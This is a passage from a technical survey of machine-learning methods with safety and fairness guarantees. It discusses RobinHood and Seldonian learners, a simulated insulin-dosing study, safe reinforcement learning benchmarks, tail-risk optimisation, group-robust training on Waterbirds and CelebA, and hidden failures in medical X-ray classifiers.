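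RobinHood's baselines included POEM and Offset Tree, two standard learners for bandit problems. NaïveFairBandit was a more informative baseline. It has the same constraints as RobinHood but checks them on the data it used to search for a solution, with no held-out test, and it never returns No Solution Found (NSF). Comparing it with RobinHood isolates the effect of the safety test, which the grade regression experiment could not do.

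The loan experiment used German credit records, which the Seldonian Toolkit's documentation describes as covering 1,000 people with 20 attributes each. Metevier and colleagues trained on up to 400 of the records and tested on the rest. In one comparison, the approval rates for men and women could differ by at most 23 percentage points. Over 50 trials, the standard learners soon began to return policies within this limit without being required to, because the most profitable policies happened to satisfy it. RobinHood also found such policies, but its reward was lower with few records and caught up gradually as the training set grew. With this definition of fairness and this tolerance, a bank would have gained little from the guarantee beyond the assurance that it provides.

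The researchers also compared RobinHood, which learned from a batch of data, with algorithms designed to learn fairly from one decision at a time. They conceded that the comparison was not entirely fair. A statistical model fitted to the loan records supplied the rewards. RobinHood kept its failure rate within the permitted 5% in these 50 trials.

The reoffending experiment again used 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing. The limit compared how often the policy made a given decision for white defendants and for another racial group.

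In the reviews NeurIPS published of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), one referee noted that the competitors' failure rates came close to RobinHood's as the training sets grew, and asked why. The loan comparison suggests one reason, which is that the best policies were sometimes acceptable anyway. Sampling error also shrinks with more data, which would help NaïveFairBandit in particular.

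Another referee asked why RobinHood returns NSF instead of a policy that picks actions at random, since such a policy treats everyone alike. A random policy would work for loans if the only requirement were equal approval rates, although a bank probably wouldn't want to use one. It would not work with the biased tutorial, because it would assign women to that tutorial as often as men, and only the women would learn the wrong definition.

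The same referee thought that a simpler competitor would "already do pretty well": a learner that imposes the same limit through a Lagrange multiplier.

### Later comparisons by other researchers

Six years later, a group led from Johns Hopkins University built a learner of that type in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025). They began with a system that chooses when to remind patients to collect a prescription. Women already collected theirs more often than men. Training the system for the highest overall collection rate widened the difference, apparently because the policy moved towards message times that worked well for women.

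Their method limits the difference between the groups' expected rewards to ε, which the user can set to the difference under the present policy. When the estimated difference exceeds ε, the algorithm gives more weight to the worse-off group's rewards and less to the other group's (1.3 and 0.7, for instance). If a weight became negative, the algorithm would reduce the difference by actively making one group worse off, which Guo and colleagues warn against. Capping the multipliers at a low enough value prevents this.

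The experiments use a doubly robust estimator to estimate rewards for actions that nobody took. A model predicts each reward, and the recorded outcomes correct the model's errors, giving more weight to actions that the new policy favours. The estimate remains sound if either the model or the weights are right.

Guo and colleagues argue that RobinHood is hard to apply to large data sets with many variables because its search tries out policies without using gradients. They also consider its guarantee over-conservative and report that their own method balances reward and disparity better.

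The criticism of the search is well founded, but it does not affect the safety test, which would work equally well on a candidate found by gradient descent. Whether the criticism of the guarantee holds depends on what the user wants. Guo and colleagues prove that their training procedure converges, but not that the true difference stays within ε with probability 1 − δ, and their algorithm cannot return NSF. A learner that accepts a higher risk of breaking the limit can usually earn more reward, so the comparison is hard to judge without both methods' failure rates.

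Results from neural networks give another reason to measure harm on held-out data. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares four constrained training algorithms with ordinary training and with training that uses a fairness penalty, over ten runs of each on American census data on income. Under ordinary training, a measure of the difference in error rates between groups was 0.124 on the training data and 0.155 on the test data, so a limit of 0.14 would have been met on the first but not on the second. The constrained algorithms were generally fairer than both baselines, but one differed little from ordinary training, and the one that scored best on a calibration-type measure was the least accurate of the four. None of these algorithms has a safety test.

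*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses Fairlearn as intended, to limit the difference between groups' selection rates to 0.2. The paper's guarantee concerns how likely a developer is to find a better model by training more models. A developer could use it to decide when to stop searching, but it would not show that the current model is acceptable.

The gap in the Brazilian data may not be typical of student records either. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) compares four standard classifiers with two fairness-aware ones, including the method behind Fairlearn, on several other datasets. On data from PISA, an international school assessment, two standard classifiers, a support vector machine and a decision tree, stood out for their fairness scores. On another dataset, the scores varied widely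 from model to model. Each result comes from a single split, with 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, which is not enough to estimate how often any of these classifiers would exceed a limit.

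## Simulated treatment and control tasks

Predicting a grade or granting a loan takes one decision per person, but an insulin calculator or a robot makes many, and each can change the situation in which it makes the next. Reinforcement learning deals with such sequences of decisions. Thomas and colleagues tested their approach to it on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, a condition in which the body produces too little insulin to control blood sugar. The simulator let them run any dosing rule for hundreds of days and measure how much harm it did.

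### The patient and the dosing rule

Following a policy for one episode, here one day, produces a history, and the return is that history's score.

The simulator, T1DMS, models human metabolism, and the US Food and Drug Administration has approved it as a substitute for animal trials in pre-clinical testing. The simulated adult eats three meals a day, of random sizes and at random times. Before each meal, a formula sets the dose:

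units of insulin = (blood sugar − 108) / CF + carbohydrate / CR.

Blood sugar is measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), with a target of 108, and carbohydrate is measured in grams. CF and CR must be tuned for each patient. With CF = 12 and CR = 10, someone with a reading of 168 who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate injects 5 + 6 = 11 units. A lower CR means a larger dose. For this patient, a CR of about 10 works well, while 8.5 often causes low blood sugar.

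Thomas and colleagues supposed that a doctor had narrowed CR to between 8.5 and 11 and CF to between 10 and 15. Each day, the calculator drew a random pair of settings from these ranges. Without this variation, the records would contain no evidence about other settings. The learner then had to find a better region to draw from among 27 candidates, each covering a quarter of the doctor's region.

### Two scores for the same day

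The penalty for each minute is the squared distance between the blood sugar reading and the target of 108, divided by 1,623 if the reading is below the target and by 3,246 if it is above. The day's return is minus the average penalty. The standard learner's objective therefore already penalised low blood sugar twice as heavily as high blood sugar at the same distance from the target.

The harm measure uses the same formula but excludes readings above 108. Under the limit, a new region must not cause more expected harm than the doctor's region, with a permitted failure probability δ of 0.05.

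This measure is a rough guide to danger because it starts counting at 108, while doctors usually put hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, at 70 or below. A whole day at a harmless 100 scores 0.039, the same as a day with twenty minutes at a dangerous 40 and the rest on target. A new region could therefore satisfy the limit while replacing many harmless dips with an occasional emergency. Counting the minutes at or below 70 would exclude the harmless dips, but a minute at 69 would then count as much as a minute at 40.

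### Estimating a policy from another policy's records

Nobody had tried the 27 candidate regions separately, so both learners had to estimate each region's return from days on which the calculator used the doctor's region. Importance sampling does this by weighting each recorded history by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, the same kind of reweighting that conformal policy control uses.

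The weights become unstable when a history contains many random decisions, because each weight is the product of the ratios for those decisions. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, that history has a weight of about 58. A few histories can then dominate the estimate. Thomas and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the settings once a day, which leaves one ratio per day.

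Their version of the estimator also rescales the weights. Since every region here has uniform probabilities, a day gets a weight of 1 if its settings fell inside the candidate region and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then the average over the matching days. With 50 days of records, each candidate has only 12 or 13 matching days on average.

To reduce the noise, the researchers added a control variate, a correction based on predictions from a model, in this case a second simulated patient with similar responses. When the model predicted a poor score because the day's meals were large, the correction removed some of that effect from the estimate. The model was not accurate enough to be used alone to choose the settings, since the ones that suited it best caused frequent low blood sugar in the simulated patient being treated.

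### Why penalising low blood sugar was not enough

The standard learner chose the candidate with the highest estimated return. The quasi-Seldonian learner used the same records, candidates and estimates, but first discarded every candidate whose harm it could not show to be lower than that of the doctor's region after allowing for sampling error in both estimates. It then chose the remaining candidate with the highest estimated return. If none remained, it reported No Solution Found (NSF) and the doctor's region stayed in use.

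Because there are only 27 candidates, this algorithm can test all of them on the same records instead of splitting its data. It divides δ by 28, with one share for each candidate and one for the doctor's region. In large samples, this correction widens each t-test margin from about 1.6 standard errors to about 2.9.

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials with each amount of data, from five days to a year. The standard learner often returned a region that made low blood sugar worse, but the quasi-Seldonian learner never did. The quasi-Seldonian learner sometimes found an improvement with a month of records, and always did with about five months.

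The standard learner failed because it had too few relevant days to tell good candidates from bad ones. If a day's return has a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over 12 days has a standard error of about 0.03. The doctor's region had an expected return of −0.112, and the best settings inside it reached about −0.10, so the possible improvement was only about a third of that standard error. The candidate with the highest estimate often ranked first because of a few lucky days, which is selection error.

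A heavier penalty for low blood sugar would not have removed this noise. The published results imply that, in this experiment, every region that increased low blood sugar also had a lower expected return than the doctor's region. The standard learner was therefore failing to maximize expected return, and with perfect estimates it would have satisfied the limit.

The two learners were otherwise very similar, so the comparison isolates the effect of the safety test, including the option of changing nothing. The standard learner lacked that option because the doctor's full region was not among its 27 candidates. The comparison provides much less evidence about the value of measuring harm separately from the return, since the same changes were bad by both measures.

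More data fixed the failure here, unlike in the case of the job applicants. With roughly 75 days of records, the standard learner's failure rate had fallen to about 5%, and the quasi-Seldonian learner began to return new regions frequently at about the same point. The guarantee therefore added little waiting time compared with collecting enough data for the standard learner to become reliable. But a doctor could not have known in advance that 75 days would be enough.

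### Other limits, other patients

In further experiments, Thomas and colleagues changed the harm measure and ran 32 trials for each amount of data. When the limit applied to time spent at or below 70 mg/dL, the quasi-Seldonian learner needed more records. They suggest this is because most minutes score zero and so carry little information. The same problem would affect the interface that UMass Amherst describes, in which a medical researcher labels past blood sugar traces as acceptable or not. The learner may take longer to find a solution from these labels, although they are easier to provide than a formula.

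A limit on time with *high* blood sugar gives the clearest evidence for stating harm separately from the objective. Every candidate either broke this limit or had a lower expected return than the doctor's region. The standard learner kept increasing the time with high blood sugar even with a year of data, because its objective favoured doing so, and better estimates would have led it to break the limit more consistently. The quasi-Seldonian learner returned No Solution Found (NSF) in every trial.

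In the original experiment, by contrast, nobody had set a limit on high blood sugar, and both learners increased it. Within the doctor's region, reducing one problem made the other worse. When the researchers started from a different region, with CR between 20 and 30 and CF between 5 and 10, the quasi-Seldonian learner reduced both.

The experiments were also repeated on all ten adults in the simulator, without adjusting the starting region for each person. The quasi-Seldonian learner's failure rate stayed well below 5% for every adult and every harm measure, while the standard learner often failed. This task tests the t-test more severely than the job applicant task, because blood sugar scores do not follow the normal distribution that the t-test assumes. Without the control variate, the quasi-Seldonian learner's failure rate in the main experiment was higher, but still well below the 5%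 limit.

### From the simulator to a patient

Testing a dosing policy on each patient's own records has an advantage over a trial that measures the average benefit across many patients, because a treatment can help most people and still make some worse. Thomas and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the individual, but their guarantee compares the new policy with the old one. If the old policy causes frequent emergencies, a new one that causes almost as many can pass the test.

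Collecting the records also carries a risk, because the doctor's region included settings that often caused low blood sugar, and the calculator had to use them on some days. The safety test applies only to the change the learner makes afterwards.

The experiment also simplifies the treatment. The dosing formula ignores insulin still active from earlier injections, and the simulation leaves out exercise and keeps the background insulin dose constant. Thomas and colleagues recommend further simulations with the policy and harm measure that a clinic would use. They did not compare their learner with the established control methods in commercial systems such as the Medtronic 670G, which already have a good clinical record. They suggest that reinforcement learning could adjust the settings of such systems.

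A clinic would probably want to rerun the learner as new records came in. Each run has its own failure probability, so twelve monthly runs at δ = 0.05 have up to a 60% chance of at least one failure. Thomas and colleagues suggest that confidence sequences, which remain valid when checked repeatedly, could provide a guarantee for the whole series of runs.

### Robots that learn by trial and error

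Many reinforcement learners collect new data with each version of their policy, so they can cause harm throughout training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated control tasks for comparing learners on this problem. The layout changes randomly between episodes, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

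Each task gives a reward for completing it and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. The learner should find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at most d, a limit the user chooses. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the final policy's return, its cost, and the average cost over all of training. The last figure matters because a penalty that produces a safe final policy may still allow many accidents during training.

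Ray and colleagues also answered the objection that constraints merely move the problem, since a badly written cost function can be as harmful as a badly written reward. They replied that a system can learn costs from examples or preferences that people supply, just as it can learn rewards. They also conjectured that costs would transfer better between tasks, because a robot should avoid striking people whatever it is building. Their benchmark did not test these arguments for separating costs from rewards.

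Two of the standard learners were Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), both of which limit how far a single update can change the policy. The researchers ran each in its ordinary form and in a Lagrangian form, which adjusts a penalty on cost during training. PPO and its Lagrangian version share the same basic learning method but treat cost differently. The researchers used the ordinary versions to check that doing the task well did not automatically produce safe behaviour.

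The benchmark also included Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam helped develop. CPO calculates a new penalty coefficient at every update, and it did worse than the Lagrangian methods. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* page describes this as overturning an earlier result in the field, and adds that the hardest tasks may have been too difficult for the methods of the time.

### Return, cost and violations in newer benchmarks

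By 2026, faster simulators had made broader comparisons practical. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary PPO with seven methods that account for cost, including a version of PPO with a fixed penalty. It used eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. In one, a spider-like robot has to keep some of its legs off the ground, and each higher level adds another leg that it must keep raised.

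Tomilin and colleagues trained each method ten times from different random starting points, for 500 million steps each time, and measured the final policy over 128 episodes. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. They also tuned each method's settings, which makes their comparison more useful than one that carefully tunes only a new method. No method was best on every task, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

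Costs during training can be much higher than the final score indicates. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares three ways of adjusting the multiplier in PPO. The ordinary method adjusts the multiplier only after costs have risen or fallen, so its response can lag behind the robot's behaviour. The PID method also reacts to the size of the current excess cost and how fast it is changing. The proposed ADRC method uses a technique from control engineering to estimate disturbances and try to compensate for them.

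| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% violations, average cost 84 | 85%, cost 69 | 50%, cost 34 |
| CarCircle | 47% violations, average cost 34 | 53%, cost 31 | 21%, cost 19 |
| RacecarGoal | 81% violations, average cost 54 | 72%, cost 49 | 47%, cost 30 |

The published margins on these violation rates range from 13 to 25 percentage points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even the best method broke the limit about half the time on two of the three tasks. On CarCircle, PID broke the limit more often than the ordinary multiplier but by less on average, so which of the two did better depends on whether frequency or severity matters more.

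*SteinGate* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Lagrangian methods exceeded the cost limit for long periods of training, and CPO stayed near or above it. The proposed method kept costs lower while earning a competitive return. Both comparisons come from papers that introduce a new method, so independent tests would be valuable.

Adding up all constraint violations can also hide whether a warehouse, for example, ran out of stock or exceeded its capacity. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of practical planning problems, therefore plots the violations of each constraint separately for eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms.

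### A safe average can include disasters

Most of these benchmarks limit the expected cost of an episode, and very different policies can satisfy such a limit. Suppose the limit is 25. One robot has a cost of 20 in every episode, perhaps from brushing against soft obstacles. Another has no cost in 99% of episodes and a cost of 2,000 in the remaining 1%, when it hits a person. Each has an expected cost of 20, so both satisfy the limit.

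The limit does provide some protection. When costs cannot be negative, the probability of a cost of at least c is no more than the expected cost divided by c. With a limit of 25, a cost of 2,000 can occur in at most 1.25% of episodes, which may still be far too many. The second robot would also have no accidents in about 28% of 128-episode evaluations.

Ray and colleagues list other limits a user could choose. One restricts the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. Another restricts conditional value at risk, the mean cost over the worst cases. A limit of 0.5% on the probability of a cost above 1,000 would exclude the second robot but allow the first.

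*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets a stricter limit in its comparisons, an expected cost of zero. If costs cannot be negative, meeting this limit requires harm to have zero probability. An observed average cost of zero does not prove that it does. The reported averages cover the latest 50 training episodes, and even 50 independent episodes without harm would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with harm in almost 6% of episodes.

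The distinction also affects which comparisons are fair. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) aims to make a trained controller reach its goal with probability 1 by modifying its behaviour. Its constrained baselines have the same type of policy as the controllers it modifies, because both are based on PPO for two balancing tasks and on a method called TD3 for an underwater vehicle and a treasure-collecting robot. But the paper notes that the baselines limit only an expected cost over a fixed period, which is a weaker requirement than reaching the goal with probability 1.

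### Training on catastrophic losses

Minimising conditional value at risk gives rare disasters more influence but leaves few examples to learn from, even in a simulator. Of 50,000 simulated episodes, only 50 are in the worst 0.1%.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses extreme value theory to get more information from the other bad outcomes. The method selects a high threshold and fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the amounts by which losses exceed it. The fitted curve is then used to estimate the average loss in the far tail. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the method uses the average of the worst recorded losses instead.

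An earlier version of this approach had to recalculate the tail estimate once for every parameter in the policy, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin derive a formula that lets software calculate the effect of all the parameters together. The threshold stays fixed during each calculation.

They first tested the method on a problem with a known solution. The loss followed a generalised Pareto distribution whose scale depended on two policy parameters:

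scale = log(1 + (θ₁ − 2)² + (θ₂ + 1)²) + 2.

Both squared terms are zero at (2, −1), so that policy has the smallest tail risk. Training started at (4, −3). Each step used 2,000 simulated losses, and the objective was the average of the worst 1%. After 100 steps, the extreme value method had reached about (1.99, −0.99). By the exact formula, the average loss in the worst 1% is about 100 at the starting point and 48 at the optimum.

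The test shows that the optimisation works, but it was easy for two reasons. The losses followed exactly the distribution that the method fits, and reducing the scale lowers the average loss as well as the tail, so a standard learner would have the same optimum. Training directly on the worst simulated losses also followed a path similar to the method's.

In a harder test, from finance, the policy had to hedge a call option, a contract that requires its seller to pay out if a share price ends above a set level. The share started at 100, and the option paid out only if it ended above 140. Large upward jumps in price were rare, and the stated jump rate implies that about 2.5% of the simulated 63-day periods would contain one. A neural network set the number of shares to hold each day to offset the possible payment.

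Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained two policies with the worst 0.1% of losses as the target, one using the extreme value estimate and the other using the worst simulated losses directly. They kept the networks, training data and other settings identical, then evaluated both policies on ordinary market paths and on 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1%, measured by the option's payout.

| Hedging loss | Worst losses used directly | Extreme value method |
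|---|---|---|
| Mean, ordinary paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 95th percentile, ordinary paths | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Mean, extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest loss, extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

Extreme paths make up only 0.1% of the total, so the difference of 7.46 in their mean loss would change the overall mean by less than 0.01, and an evaluation based on average losses would miss it. The extreme value method kept its advantage on extreme paths when the researchers varied the training set from 50,000 to 400,000 paths. They warn that the improvement on these selected paths does not imply an equal reduction in risk across the whole market. Both policies were trained on tail risk, so the comparison does not measure the benefit over a standard learner that minimises average loss.

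The method works only if moderate losses help predict extreme ones. That is plausible for price movements, where moderate losses can show how quickly larger ones become rare. The method would fail for a dosing rule that causes either no harm or 1,000 units of harm, because there would be no intermediate cases to extrapolate from.

Rare outcomes are also a different problem from not knowing which policy is better. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025) address this second problem in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*. They calculate how probable different descriptions of the environment are, given the data and some prior assumptions. Their algorithm then gives extra weight to the descriptions under which a policy would do badly.

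Suppose the records leave a 90% chance that a new dosing rule causes 0.5 units of harm a day and a 10% chance that it causes 3, while the present rule is known to cause 1. The new rule's average is 0.75, so a learner that minimises expected harm would adopt it. Averaging over only the worst 10% of possibilities gives 3 for the new rule and 1 for the present one, which favours keeping the present rule. More data would show the doctor which figure was correct and remove this reason for caution, but it would not remove a known 1% chance of a severe reaction.

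## Does the failure occur outside simple demonstrations?

The demonstrations described so far used invented job applicants and simulations of a diabetes patient, robots and share prices. Benchmarks and audits provide evidence from more realistic conditions. In a benchmark, researchers take real photographs or texts, label a rare group in advance and train the same network under different objectives to measure how much the objective contributes to the failure, but the stakes are usually trivial. In an audit, researchers examine a system that is in use or meant for use. The harm can be serious, but auditors can seldom retrain the system, so the cause of the harm is harder to establish.

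### Waterbirds and blond men

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a benchmark called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

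In the second image task, models classified whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Although misclassifying hair colour harms no one, CelebA is the more natural of the two tests because nobody constructed its correlation between hair colour and gender.

The researchers compared standard training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a form of minimax training that minimises the loss of the worst-off group. The groups in Waterbirds are the four combinations of bird and background, and group DRO continually adjusts their weights while the network trains. It needs group labels for the training pictures but not for new ones.

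Each cell below gives average accuracy on test pictures, then worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the network serves worst.

| Training | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| Heavy charge on large weights | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
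| One pass through the data | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |

Under the usual settings, both methods produced networks that classified almost every training picture correctly, including the rare ones. Group weights have little influence on a network that fits its training data so closely. Group DRO did not improve accuracy on the worst group in CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues write that it did not improve results on any of their tasks at these settings, but their table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rising from 60.0% to 76.9%.

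The last two rows use regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. One technique penalises large weights, here at 1,000 to 10,000 times the default strength, and another stops training early. The regularised networks couldn't classify every training picture correctly, and those trained on the average objective did poorly on the rare group. With the strong penalty, the standard network classified 97.6% of the Waterbirds training pictures correctly but only 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Those 36 errors lowered its average accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is an example of dilution. Group DRO used the same network and penalty, so the difference between 21.3% and 84.6% comes from the objective.

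Regularisation therefore made standard training worse for the rare group and made group DRO better for it. Accuracy on small groups was still lower for new pictures than for training pictures. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, the best value they found for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 and 0.03 to the loss of a group of 3,500. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

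In a wider search over settings, the standard network reached 97.0% accuracy on average and 63.7% on its worst group, while group DRO reached 93.5% and 91.4%. On 10,000 pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set, group DRO would make 350 more errors overall. If the standard network's worst group is waterbirds on land, group DRO would make at least 32 fewer errors on that group. An error there would have to count roughly 12 times as much as any other for group DRO to have the lower weighted total. A hospital comparing two models this way would have to decide whether errors on one group of patients should count that much more.

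### Discarding most of the data

A much simpler method does about as well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) discarded pictures at random until every group was the size of the smallest, then trained in the standard way. For Waterbirds, that leaves 224 of 4,795 pictures, with 56 in each of the four groups. They also tried keeping all the data but sampling each group equally often.

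Besides the two image tasks, the comparison included MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another. Words such as "never" appear more often in contradictions, which gives the model a misleading clue. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
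| Equal groups by discarding | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Equal groups by sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |

On the image tasks, group DRO and the two balancing methods differ by no more than the variation between runs. Discarding data was also about seven times faster than group DRO and hardly depended on regularisation. Without early stopping or a strong penalty on weights, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points across four benchmarks with discarding data, and by 10.3 points with group DRO.

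The network trained on 224 balanced pictures did better than the standard learner, which had the same 56 waterbirds on land and 4,571 extra pictures, so a shortage of rare examples cannot be the whole explanation. The background predicts the label in the full data but not in the balanced data, where the network has to rely on the bird. However, the network had already learned from a large general collection of images, and Idrissi and colleagues themselves ask whether benchmarks that can be solved with so few pictures represent a real problem.

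Balancing did not perform as well as group DRO on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this is because the misleading words appear in only a small share of sentences. Removing the correlation completely would then do more harm through lost data than good, whereas group DRO can adjust the weights gradually.

Standard training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds after a search over 50 combinations of settings (first row of the table), compared with 63.7% in the earlier study. Group DRO's lead shrank from about 28 points to less than 2. This result weakens the case against standard learning more than any other in the table. Much of the failure in the earlier study evidently depended on the settings, so a fair comparison needs equal tuning.

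But the researchers chose the settings, and when to stop training, by *worst-group* accuracy on separate pictures with group labels. An algorithm used this way is only partly a standard learner, because it uses the average objective to train the model but not to select it. When the researchers selected by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks fell from 73.5% to 57.9% for standard training, and from 80.5% to 65.6% for group DRO, which is designed to protect the worst group.

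### Larger pre-trained models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested whether larger models trained on far more varied data stop relying on backgrounds, using 194 publicly available models with up to 3.6 billion parameters. A vision-language model learns from pictures and their captions, and can then classify a new picture without further training by finding the description that fits it best.

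The experiments used ImageNet, a general test of recognition, followed by CelebA and UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars picture shows a city-type or country-type car pasted onto a city or country scene, next to a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model that relies on context misclassifies the car when the scene and the second object both suggest the wrong type.

The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet (1 would mean that larger models always scored higher). For worst-group accuracy, it was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05, or no detectable relationship, on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars, where random guessing would average 50%.

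Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the model's size changed. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13, so it is safer to conclude that size has no reliable effect than that it lowers accuracy.

The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. The evidence on data quality is weaker than the paper claims. The paper attributes a 25-point gap between a filtered and an unfiltered collection of similar size to filtering alone. But another filtered collection of about that size beat the unfiltered one by only 9 points, and a third curated collection scored 4 points below the unfiltered one. These averages also mix different network designs.

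All 194 models were already trained, and the study did not compare training objectives. It shows that models much larger than ResNet50 still rely on context, but it cannot show whether the average objective caused this.

### Groups that nobody labelled

Group DRO and balancing both require someone to identify the group at risk. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by how much group labelling they need. Group DRO needs group labels throughout training, others need them only to choose between trained models, and a few need none.

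Just Train Twice belongs to the middle category. It trains a network briefly, treats the pictures that network gets wrong as the ones where the shortcut fails, and trains a second network with those pictures repeated many times. In the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, it did no better than well-tuned standard training on either image task, scoring 85.6% on Waterbirds and 75.6% on CelebA.

Group DRO can help even when the group labels are only approximate. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of sex and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for standard training. To choose such labels, a developer would still have to suspect that something related to sex was the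 problem.

In medicine, a model's failures on some groups of cases may go unnoticed. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that group-robust methods typically assume the groups are already known, which leaves open how to find them when patient records are incomplete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that checking accuracy by recorded attributes, such as age or sex, cannot reveal failures caused by image properties that nobody recorded. Software can search for clusters of errors in a network's internal features, but training tends to remove from those features the incidental variation that might define such a cluster.

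### Subtle fractures and untreated lungs

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist add finer labels to test images to look for differences in performance that the averages concealed. They use "hidden stratification" to mean that a class contains unrecognised subsets on which a model may perform differently.

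The first case was a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test set, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those classed as cervical. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total and about a third of the dozen or so that the network missed. This pattern fits dilution, though subtle fractures are also harder to see, and a network trained to favour them might still miss some. Rarity alone does not explain the results, because the network found 95.7% of fractures in the rarest location, which accounted for 5% of the total, a higher rate than for the more common cervical fractures.

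The second case contradicts dilution, because the most common kind of abnormality had the worst result. A network learned to sort X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal. The researchers measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware, which made up 11% of abnormal cases, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. The original readers had marked only 60% of the images with degenerative disease as abnormal, so the labels were poor. The disease is also visually subtle, so the case only partly supports the explanation that the target was wrong. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the poor result clinically unimportant, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

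The standard treatment for a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In a widely used public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, many of the images labelled as pneumothorax show patients who already have a drain. A radiologist who looked through the errors of a neural network trained on this collection noticed that the pneumothorax cases it missed often had no drain.

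| Pneumothorax images | AUC | Share of the network's alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had already been treated with a drain. The drain is a shortcut, like the water behind a waterbird, and relying on it improves average performance because most cases had one. The overall AUC was 0.87, which matched published results and would have reassured a hospital. But the minority without a drain need the diagnosis most, since an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

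Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tested whether software could have found these groups without a radiologist. They clustered the images by the network's internal features and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, which clearly suggested that drains were related to the errors. For the limb X-rays, the clusters barely differed in hardware or joint disease, so the same method would not have revealed the problem.

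### A health algorithm that predicted cost

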